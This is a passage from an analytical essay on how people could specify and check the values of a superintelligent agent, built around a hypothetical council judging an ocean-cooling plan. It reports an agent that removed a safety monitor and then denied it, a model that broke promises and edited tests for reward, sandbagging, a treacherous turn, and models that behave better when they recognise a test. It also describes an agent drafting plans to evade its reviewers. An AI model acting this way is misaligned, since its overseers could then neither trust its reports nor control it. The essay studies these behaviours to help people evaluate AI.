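According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action. But in the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its wider ethical judgement for now. This makes sense if Anthropic can't yet be sure that training has produced the character the constitution describes.

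Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code takes precedence over the policies of the business that deploys the model, which take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither businesses nor users can override the code's absolute constraints, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons, or its requirement that models respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Microsoft has not trained any model on the draft, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

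*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft asked the public where the code's wording is "too loose to evaluate" and how to make "human flourishing" concrete. Microsoft's first evaluations cover 15 behaviours. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one test of whether a model halts a file transfer without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. Anyone can check the result of that test, but Microsoft concedes that suitable measures of human well-being remain an open question.

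### Whether models follow the documents

A specification is only useful if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. It split the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used a language model to write 20 test prompts for each. A language model then judged whether each response complied. When a model from each of these three developers judged its own responses against its developer's guidelines, the compliance rate was 82 percent for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google.

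These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because the models studied were older, as were some of the documents, including Google's from 2022. Ahmed and colleagues also picked prompts to draw out failures as well as successes, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

In one case, several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR. Under OpenAI's document at the time, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked the responses down because the instructions were detailed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since any model trained on those scores would learn to withhold potentially life-saving instructions.

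*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. People could establish this because they can recognise the removal of a monitor.

Some clauses of a written specification are therefore easier than others for an evaluator to check when the agent is superintelligent. An engineer can test whether the agent stops when told to, at least under the test conditions. To check whether it has minimised harm, the engineer would have to foresee the consequences of its actions and of the actions it rejected. The council could ask the public whether the document describes what they want, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people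 worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec and that some of their disagreements led to changes. Their agreement shows that the wording is acceptable, but they couldn't have known what a superintelligent agent would do with that wording.

### Inferring values from behaviour

An agent could infer human values from what people do, instead of relying on people to write them down. This approach is attractive partly because people describe their own values badly. Muehlhauser and Helm recount an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn.

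Behaviour has a problem of its own, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. She may want to win and have made a mistake, or she may want to lose to her young son and have played well. To put this generally, let $R$ be what a person wants, $p$ the way she turns wants into actions, mistakes included, and $\pi$ everything she would do in every situation. Behaviour shows only the combination:

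$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any set of wants $R$, some $p$ makes this equation true. She might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, or she might be perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite, always choosing the option she considers worst. We can't find out which by observing her more, because $\pi$ already includes everything she would ever do.

Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that here this preference favours the wrong answers. The explanation "she wants whatever she does" takes hardly any more words than a description of her behaviour. An accurate account of her wants and weaknesses also has to record which of her actions were mistakes, so it is likely to be longer.

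One reply, which Muehlhauser and Helm mention, is a 2004 method by Nielsen and Jensen that treats inconsistent choices as random deviations from stable preferences. This works if the deviations are random, but many human mistakes are systematic, such as repeatedly putting off a visit to the dentist. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to have a program learn the pattern of mistakes instead of assuming one. The program inferred preferences better than one with the wrong assumption, but the approximations it needed reduced accuracy by more than learning the pattern improved it.

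Muehlhauser and Helm suggest looking for human values in the brain. Neuroscientists distinguish a habitual system, which repeats whatever worked before, from a deliberate one, which imagines outcomes. If the deliberate system is more consistent, its valuations might be the preferences to extract, and the rest might be error. This method uses more than behaviour, so the 2018 proof doesn't rule it out. But a person who gives money to a beggar out of habit may well endorse the habit, and a brain scan can't show that she is wrong to endorse it.

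The most convincing reply is that people work out what others want all the time. Anyone watching the chess game would guess correctly, because people share many assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and a model trained on their writing can learn them. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the assumptions have to come from something other than behaviour and simplicity. Shared assumptions are probably good enough for ordinary choices, but they are least reliable on questions where people have no shared experience, such as whether they would want engineered weather.

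A person can correct an agent that has misread her taste in food, but the agent has to interpret the correction, just as it interprets her other behaviour. Suppose a council votes down an agent's plan to cool summers by altering the ocean. The agent can conclude that people value an untouched ocean, or that they want cooler summers and voted by mistake. If it settles on the second conclusion, it can interpret every later protest as the same mistake.

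### Naming a process instead of a list

Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines this approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The council would only have to say whose reflection counts and how they should reflect, without having to know what they would end up valuing.

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), under which the agent should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The agent should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and refrain from acting where they conflict. The proposal resembles the theories of well-being that appeal to a better-informed self, but it applies to humanity as a whole.

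Muehlhauser and Helm favour this family of proposals. Extrapolation could respect people's wishes about their own wishes, as when Mary wants cake but wishes that she didn't. It could remove contradictions that people would resolve if they noticed them. It also leaves room for moral progress, whereas a fixed list of values would preserve the opinions of whoever wrote it. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that it remains open which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to start from, how far those values would converge, and whether the agent could carry out the extrapolation without doing unacceptable harm. They think the clause about growing up further together is especially vulnerable. Their concern is reasonable because people who grow up together come to agree partly through persuasion, but also because some of them tire of arguing and give in.

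Only the agent could carry out the extrapolation, so only the agent would know whether it had met the specification. Yudkowsky considered adding a last judge, a person who would see a forecast of the outcome and could only approve or veto it. The judge could stop an obvious catastrophe. But the agent would prepare the forecast, and even an accurate forecast of a good outcome might look strange to the judge, much as a modern city would to someone from the 11th century.

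In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered dropping human wishes altogether. Under his moral rightness proposal, the agent does whatever is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. This could go badly for people even if the agent made no mistakes. If the true theory were that only pleasure matters, the agent would have to turn everything, including humanity, into whatever material produces the most pleasure. Under his moral permissibility proposal, the agent does what humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer among the morally permissible actions. That might spare us, unless only the best possible action is ever permissible, in which case both proposals require the same action.

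Nobody could confirm that an agent had done what is morally best. People still disagree about ethics after more than two thousand years of argument, so they could not tell whether a surprising verdict from the agent was a discovery or an error. Moral permissibility is a little easier to judge because people agree more about what is forbidden than about what is best. A council could at least recognise a clear violation, such as the agent killing people.

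Christiano proposed a formal version in 2012. It uses detailed recordings of one person's brain to pick out a program that behaves as that person would. The definition then places this simulated person in a virtual room with a computer of unlimited power and as much time as she likes. Eventually she writes down a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The agent's goal is to maximise whatever function she would write. The agent never has to run the simulation, because it can reason about what she would write, just as a mathematician can prove things about a number without calculating all its digits.

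An advantage of this proposal over the others is that its specification consists of mathematics, so it has a definite answer and experts could inspect every line before switching the agent on. They would still have to trust that a person could think alone for millions of years without going mad, and that the program matched her. They could not check whether the agent had estimated her answer correctly, because no physical computer could finish the calculation that produces it.

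### Whether the agent would become ethical by itself

This work might be unnecessary if a superintelligent agent were bound to work out good goals for itself. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues carefully that this could happen. His example is the machine in Bostrom's story, which a company builds to maximise paperclips and which ends up turning people into paperclips.

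Petersen first argues that nobody can completely program even the goal of making paperclips. Programmers can't settle in advance every question about what counts as one, such as whether to include staples, a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one that could never hold paper because no paper is left. The machine therefore has to learn what its goal is. Petersen proposes that it fill in a vague goal by making its aims and beliefs fit together coherently, as people do when they work out what they really want. This is his response to the objection that a machine can't learn its goal, because learning needs a standard of success and that standard would be the real goal. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself.

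Petersen's next argument is about coherence over time. He borrows a case from the philosopher Sharon Street about Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts by cooperating with its later versions. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so a machine has no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant. Petersen holds that the line is no sharper looking backwards, so the machine will see its designers as earlier parts of the same chain of purposes and try to make its goal fit theirs, which was to make paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals blend into those of other people, and he thinks fitting one's own goals to everybody's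 is more or less what ethics is.

Petersen raises the main objections himself. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. A goal might also be simple enough to program exactly, such as a count of objects of one alloy and shape, which would leave the machine nothing to learn. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, because his argument fails if any of its steps is false.

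Even that looks too generous to Petersen's argument, because its backward step is weak. An agent has a practical reason to keep its later versions loyal to its goals, since they will carry those goals out, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. People know that evolution shaped them to have as many descendants as possible, yet most of them use contraception without feeling incoherent. The argument also leaves out the possibility that a developer, by adjusting a network's weights during training, can give it a complicated goal that nobody programmed and that the network never reasoned its way to.

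Even if Petersen were right, the council would have no way of knowing it. An agent that had reasoned its way to a better ethics than ours might well recommend things we find wrong, and it would have excellent arguments for them, but so would an agent that wanted something else and needed the council's vote.

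## What can be inferred about an agent whose moves cannot be predicted

The council can't foresee what a superintelligent agent will propose, and it can't follow the reasoning behind the proposal. People are in much the same position with a strong chess program, yet they can predict very reliably who will win. If the same kind of prediction worked for the cooling plan, the council could approve it without understanding it.

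### Predicting the result without the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of the editor's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge would have needed to be as clever as the character to invent what the character would think of.

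Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

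The result of a game is much easier to predict. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the stronger player's lead in rating points and $E$ is her average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives $E = 1/(1+0.01)$, or about 0.99. A club player rated 2,000 who faces a program rated 2,800 can seldom predict its next move confidently, but she should expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while being confident of the outcome it will reach.

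Arbital explains a chess player's confidence that Deep Blue will beat her by imagining a second program, RandomBlue. In each position, the player estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move she thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, she has probably missed something and her position is worse than she thought. Her forecast of the result depends on what she knows about how Deep Blue chooses its moves, which her list of probabilities leaves out.

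A commenter on Arbital's page objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who got through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. The council could predict the agent faster by running a second copy of it, but the copy would only produce the same plan.

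The council already has a copy of the plan, so it needs to judge whether the plan is good rather than predict it. Reading the plan may not help with that. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee its options. Such an agent need not be smarter than people, since it may just search among options they rarely consider. It is strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts that let it win in ways people wouldn't recognise even when shown, just as people in the 11th century wouldn't have recognised from an air conditioner's design that it would cool air.

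Very simple games are an exception. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can do no better than draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Arbital notes that this holds only if the agent is limited to moves on the board. If it could turn its transistors into a radio, it could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The exception doesn't cover the cooling plan, because the plan takes place in an ocean, where nobody can list the possible moves.

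### Competence and a known aim

The chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win only if she assumes that it is much better at chess than she is and that it is trying to win. If Deep Blue had no skill, she would in effect be playing RandomBlue. She also can't say who will win without knowing what Deep Blue is trying to do, because a grandmaster who is trying to lose will lose almost every time, and greater skill makes the loss more certain.

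A famous example comes from the game of Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play so early. One commentator thought it was a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play there about once in 10,000 times. The stone proved useful later, AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move, and AlphaGo answered with several moves that also looked bad. This time the moves were bad, and AlphaGo lost the game.

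The experts therefore couldn't tell AlphaGo's good surprising moves from its bad ones just by looking at them. They could tell afterwards because everyone knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, the rules of Go define a win, and each game was over within hours. The council has no rule that defines success for the cooling plan, and it would have to wait eleven years to see the result.

We can more safely assume that a superintelligent agent is competent than that it has the aim we intended. An incompetent agent wouldn't be superintelligent, but training may have given the agent an aim that nobody chose. Whether its surprising moves help us depends on that aim. Deep Blue's unexpected moves are bad for the player because she is its opponent, but they would be good for her if it were her partner. Similarly, the weekly doses that nobody can explain are probably a clever improvement if the agent shares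 the council's aim and probably serve some other purpose if it doesn't, but they would look equally strange in both cases.

The council might try to infer the agent's aim from its record. Arbital suggests that if the consequences of an agent's past actions have a short description, that description may be its goal. Suppose the agent's last hundred projects all benefited people, as far as anyone can tell. "It aims to benefit people" is a short description of this record, but so is "it aims to get people's approval". The two aims lead to different actions only where people would approve of something that harms them or reject something that helps them. The council couldn't work out which aim the agent has from another hundred successes of the same kind.

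An agent's methods are often easier to recognise than its goals. In an example from Arbital, we find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Likewise, engineers who inspected the agent's release ships could confirm what the council already believed, that the ships were very well designed for spreading the compound.

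### Whether trained models aim at approval

Current models provide some evidence on whether training produces an agent that aims at approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. When the grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what they intend, so reward-seeking is hard to detect.

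Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is how far the model's behaviour follows the grader when the preferences swap:

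$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$R$ is how often the model shows some behaviour $f$. In the first term, the model believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the developers $D$ prefer the opposite. In the second term, it believes the reverse. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the developers'.

The researchers used such an elaborate method because a capable model may treat a statement about the grader in its instructions as a test, and do what it thinks the testers want. Changing the model's beliefs about only one party doesn't work either. In an early trial, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law prefers a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style.

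In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and was then given a programming task it couldn't finish without that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke its promise, for two versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
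|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An inspector who saw only the late version that believed in an honest grader would find that it kept its word 91 percent of the time, and would probably think it more honest than either early version.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless coding style choices. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one of the style comparisons, that model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

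This is good evidence that training can make a model give more weight to its grader, but it comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the o3 versions had no safety training. We can't infer from it how a superintelligent agent would turn out. It still raises a concern for the council, because a vote is also a grade. An agent trained on human judgements might treat the council's approval as the goal and benefiting people as one way to get it.

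Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The difference matters a great deal once the agent is powerful. An agent that values approval for its own sake still has a reason to earn it, if only by fooling people, but one that sought approval to gain power no longer does.

### Sceptical theism and the treacherous turn

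In 2015 the legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared this worry to an old argument about God. The argument from evil, in its usual modern form, runs as follows:

1. A perfectly good, all-powerful and all-knowing God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it.
2. Some suffering seems to serve no greater good. The philosopher William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it.
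3. So some suffering probably serves no greater good.
4. So such a God probably doesn't exist.

Sceptical theists accept that the deer's suffering seems pointless but deny that it is therefore probably pointless. They argue that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, and the connections between them, are representative of all those that God would know of.

Danaher finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics of Bostrom had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a sealed simulation, testing it many times and releasing it if it always behaved well. Bostrom replied that an AI with unfriendly goals could realize that behaving well would get it released. It would cooperate until it was strong enough that human opposition didn't matter, then act on its real goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

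| | God | A superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|
| What people observe | Suffering that seems pointless | Behaviour that seems benevolent |
| What they infer | It probably is pointless | It probably is benevolent |
| Why the sceptic rejects the inference | God may have reasons beyond our understanding | The agent may have plans beyond our understanding |

The inference about God starts from apparent evil and the one about the agent from apparent good, but someone who accepts the scepticism can apply it to both the harm and the good the agent appears to do. If our grasp of goods and harms is too narrow to judge God's reasons, it may also be too narrow to judge a superintelligence's. The collapse of a fishery might then be a necessary step towards something better, and a decade of record harvests might be a step towards something worse, so neither would settle whether the cooling plan was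 a benefit.

The theist, however, already believes on other grounds that God is perfectly good and only has to explain away evidence against it, whereas the council has no such grounds for trusting the agent. A supporter of the plan who says that the agent must have its reasons is right, but acting on those reasons may not benefit people.

Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. Danaher describes a walker who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If the child's suffering may be necessary for some greater good that nobody can imagine, the walker has no idea whether to untie her. The critics think that he obviously should, so they conclude that the scepticism must be wrong. Some theists deny that the scepticism would leave him unsure what to do.

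Danaher argues that the treacherous turn has a similar drawback. Bostrom allowed that an AI might pretend to be less capable than it is, as well as pretend to be friendly, by failing tests on purpose. In that case, a dangerous AI might already exist. Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could have been hiding its abilities and waiting to act.

This leaves Bostrom with a dilemma. If such suspicions are absurd, he should give up or revise the idea behind them, and cautious testing becomes defensible again. If they are reasonable, people should be far more worried than Bostrom is, and should probably stop all AI research at once. They couldn't weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, because they couldn't tell whether what had benefited them so far would prove beneficial in the long run. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions.

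To support the first of them, Danaher compares Bostrom to David Hume, who pointed out that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Everyone sensibly ignores this in daily life. But the comparison is a poor one because an agent, unlike the sun, might gain a great deal from being trusted, and it could produce the same spotless record whether or not it deserved the trust. Employers already know that a bookkeeper who has been honest with small sums may still steal a large one.

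The case for stopping all research also goes too far. An AI could be deceiving its testers, but that doesn't make it likely, and nobody had any reason to think that Watson could plan a deception. The dilemma treats good behaviour as either nearly conclusive evidence that an AI is safe or no evidence at all, but the strength of the evidence can also fall in between, and we can calculate it.

### How much approval is worth

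Suppose that good and bad proposals are equally likely before anyone examines them. The council's experts then study the cooling plan and approve it. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the plan is good:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approval})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{bad})}$$

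The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the experts' approval indicates that a proposal is good. If experts approve 90 percent of good proposals and 10 percent of bad ones, the ratio is 9. If they instead approve 80 percent of bad ones, it falls to 1.125.

| Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Chance that an approved plan is good | Chance that a rejected plan is good |
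|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

The experts in the bottom row are as good at recognising good plans as those in the top row, but the council learns almost nothing from their approval. It also learns less from their rejection than from a rejection by the experts in the top row.

Good experts can easily end up in the bottom row. Suppose they miss only one bad plan in ten. A superintelligent agent with bad aims could draft many plans, predict how the experts would react to each, and submit one that they would miss. With even fifteen drafts, if the experts' mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one would get through is $1-0.9^{15}$, or 79 percent.

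Consulting more experts would help if each panel judged independently. Approval by three panels, each with a ratio of 9, would raise the chance that the plan is good to 99.9 percent, but if each had a ratio of 1.125, the chance would rise only to 59 percent. Real panels do worse because their members read the same textbooks and tend to miss the same things.

The starting odds matter too. If only one proposal in ten is good, approval raises the chance that a proposal is good to 50 percent with the better ratio and 11 percent with the worse one. In a July 2026 post, Redwood Research treats confidence in a model's alignment the same way, with a prior based on how its developers trained it and an update from tests before release. It points out that passing the tests is evidence of alignment only if they would have caught a misaligned model. The tests would miss a misaligned model that can evade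 detection, or one whose training accidentally made its bad behaviour harder to see.

To keep the ratio high, the council has to make it difficult for bad plans in particular to win approval. It could rely on evidence that the agent can't shape, such as measurements from instruments the agent didn't design. It could also keep its experts' verdicts out of the agent's training, so that the agent doesn't learn from them how the experts judge. This would help with a weaker system, but a superintelligent agent may be able to predict their verdicts from everything else it knows about people.

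The council could also mix known bad plans in with the agent's and count how many the experts approve. Researchers have measured the errors of human evaluators in similar ways. But people would have to write the bad plans, and those would probably be easier to catch than the agent's bad plans, so the count would make the experts look better than they are.

A more promising approach is to keep the agent from knowing when it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a game in which an agent can't tell a test from real use. A misaligned agent will sometimes misbehave in the test because it could be in real use, while an aligned agent never will, so the tester can identify some misaligned agents before release. A misaligned agent that passes the test will still behave well some of the time after release, because it could still be in the test.

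This works only if the agent can't tell it is being tested, and current models often can. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 80 percent of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The institute has since tested newer models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

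Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's audit of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that the model recognised a test in 43 percent of transcripts, but gave little indication of how its behaviour changed, as cheema complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described an experiment that took only a couple of days and gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when one added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

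Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI that compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly identified what the test measured, but 23 percent when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick. The tests matched the real work only approximately, but the results are consistent with models responding to what they infer the grader wants, sometimes wrongly. A superintelligent agent would presumably make that mistake less often.

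### What no agent can forecast

Even a superintelligent agent's competence has limits, because some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences in how they start grow very quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, works through the example of a pinball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide. Two balls that start a tiny distance $\varepsilon_0$ apart hit the curved surface at slightly different angles, so they separate further on the way to the next disk. After $N$ bounces they are at least about

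$$\varepsilon_N\approx 5^N\varepsilon_0$$

apart. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the width of an atom, the distance after 12 bounces is 2.4 centimetres. One ball could then hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than this, so no agent can predict the path for more than about 12 bounces, however intelligent it is.

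The weather is chaotic, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for detailed forecasts at about ten days. Averages are often predictable beyond that, so the agent may be able to forecast that the planet will cool by one degree over a decade, but the agent can't know whether it will rain in Lagos on a particular day in the sixth year. To steer a chaotic system, the agent would have to keep measuring and adjusting as small errors grew.

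The council can therefore ask how the agent chooses the weekly doses, even without understanding the chemistry. The changes in dose make sense if the agent will set each one from the latest measurements, or if they follow the seasons. But if the agent has already fixed every dose for eleven years and says that each one suits the weather in its week, it is claiming to know something that no agent could know. The council should then reject that explanation, whatever it thinks of the rest of the plan.

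Chaos may also protect the council a little. Parts of the human brain seem to be chaotic over less than a second, so AI Impacts argues that an agent probably couldn't simulate a person exactly and try out arguments on the simulation until one worked. People may therefore be harder to manipulate than some fear. This is only mildly reassuring, because persuasion doesn't require exact predictions. Advertisers persuade people without knowing what any one customer will do, and an agent choosing among fifteen drafts only has to know what experts usually miss.

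Chaos also does not erase a superintelligent agent's advantage over people. AI Impacts notes that good pinball players avoid unpredictability by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps where they know what it will do. An agent that wants reliable results has the same reason to stay with the predictable parts of the world, or to make other parts more predictable. For example, it could dam a river or give people fewer choices.

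## When it is rational to let a better-informed agent decide

Chaos limits what a superintelligent agent can forecast, but the agent would still know far more about the cooling plan than the council does. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's beliefs are probably more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever we can. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* calls this principle a heuristic, which leaves room for exceptions.

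Deference means using another agent's judgement in place of one's own, in belief or in decision. The council defers in belief if it accepts the agent's forecast that temperatures will fall by one degree, and in decision if it lets the agent choose whether to release the compound. Bostrom's argument is about beliefs and doesn't automatically extend to decisions. A patient can trust a surgeon's knowledge completely and still not want him to decide on an operation that earns him a large fee.

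### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers have usually described deference with a principle called reflection: when you learn an expert's probabilities, adopt them. Let $\pi$ stand for the council's probabilities and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. For any set of probabilities $\rho$ that the expert might have,

$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)=\rho$$

Someone who follows the reflection principle adopts an expert's probabilities as their own, so if a weather forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance, they do too. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this principle fails when experts are not certain that they are the right people to follow. Suppose a council wants to follow the best-informed oceanographer in the world. That person is Ana, but she is only 80 percent sure that she is the best informed. If the council learns that she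 is, it has to be certain of it. But reflection also requires the council to adopt all of Ana's opinions, including her 80 percent confidence that she is the best informed, and it can't do both.

A superintelligent agent should probably have doubts of this kind, because it can't rule out errors in its training that it is unable to notice. The council therefore needs a principle that works for experts who doubt themselves.

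The most popular revision of the deference principle is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and the expert always assigns 80 percent probability to the wrong one. Her opinions depend on the state, so learning that she is the expert would tell her which state the world is in and correct her mistake. The revised principle therefore allows us to defer to her. But anyone who let her use her actual opinions to bet on their behalf would lose every time.

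Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, you defer to an expert if you would rather have her probabilities than your own used for every decision, given your own goals. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call total trust:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[X\mid \mathbb{E}_{P}(X)\ge t\right]\ge t$$

Here $X$ is any uncertain quantity, such as next year's fish catch, and $t$ is any threshold. If the council learns that the expert expects a catch of at least a million tonnes, it should also expect at least a million tonnes, but it doesn't have to match her estimate exactly.

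To see why the two are connected, suppose the condition fails. On learning that the expert expects a catch of at least a million tonnes, the council would still expect only 900,000. Someone offers the council a choice between a dollar for every tonne caught and a fixed payment of just under a million dollars. The expert would choose the dollar per tonne exactly when the council expects it to bring in less than the fixed payment. So by its own estimates, the council would do better to take the fixed payment than to let her choose.

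Dorst and colleagues illustrate total trust with two possible worlds. You give each a probability of 0.5. The expert gives the actual world a probability of 0.9 if it is the first and 0.8 if it is the second. Suppose you must choose between a sure 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 in the first world and nothing in the second.

| Actual world | Expert's probability for the first world | Expert's choice | Payoff |
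|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | The bet | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | The sure amount | 0.5 |

The two worlds are equally likely, so deferring yields 0.75 on average, while deciding for yourself yields 0.5 whichever option you pick. The expert is never certain which world is actual, so she is never certain what an expert's probabilities would be, and the reflection principle would rule her out.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. In the two-world case, your probability for the first world has a squared error of 0.25 in either world, while the expert's averages 0.025. Dorst and colleagues' result covers measures that score estimates of one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends it to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

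The condition has to hold for quantities as well as for events. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three worlds in which you should follow an expert's confidence on every yes-or-no question. Yet in every world the expert would accept a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the world, while you expect it to lose 0.26 on average. Similarly, the council might trust the agent about whether each side effect will occur and still have reason not to let it weigh them all against each other.

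### When the agent has other aims

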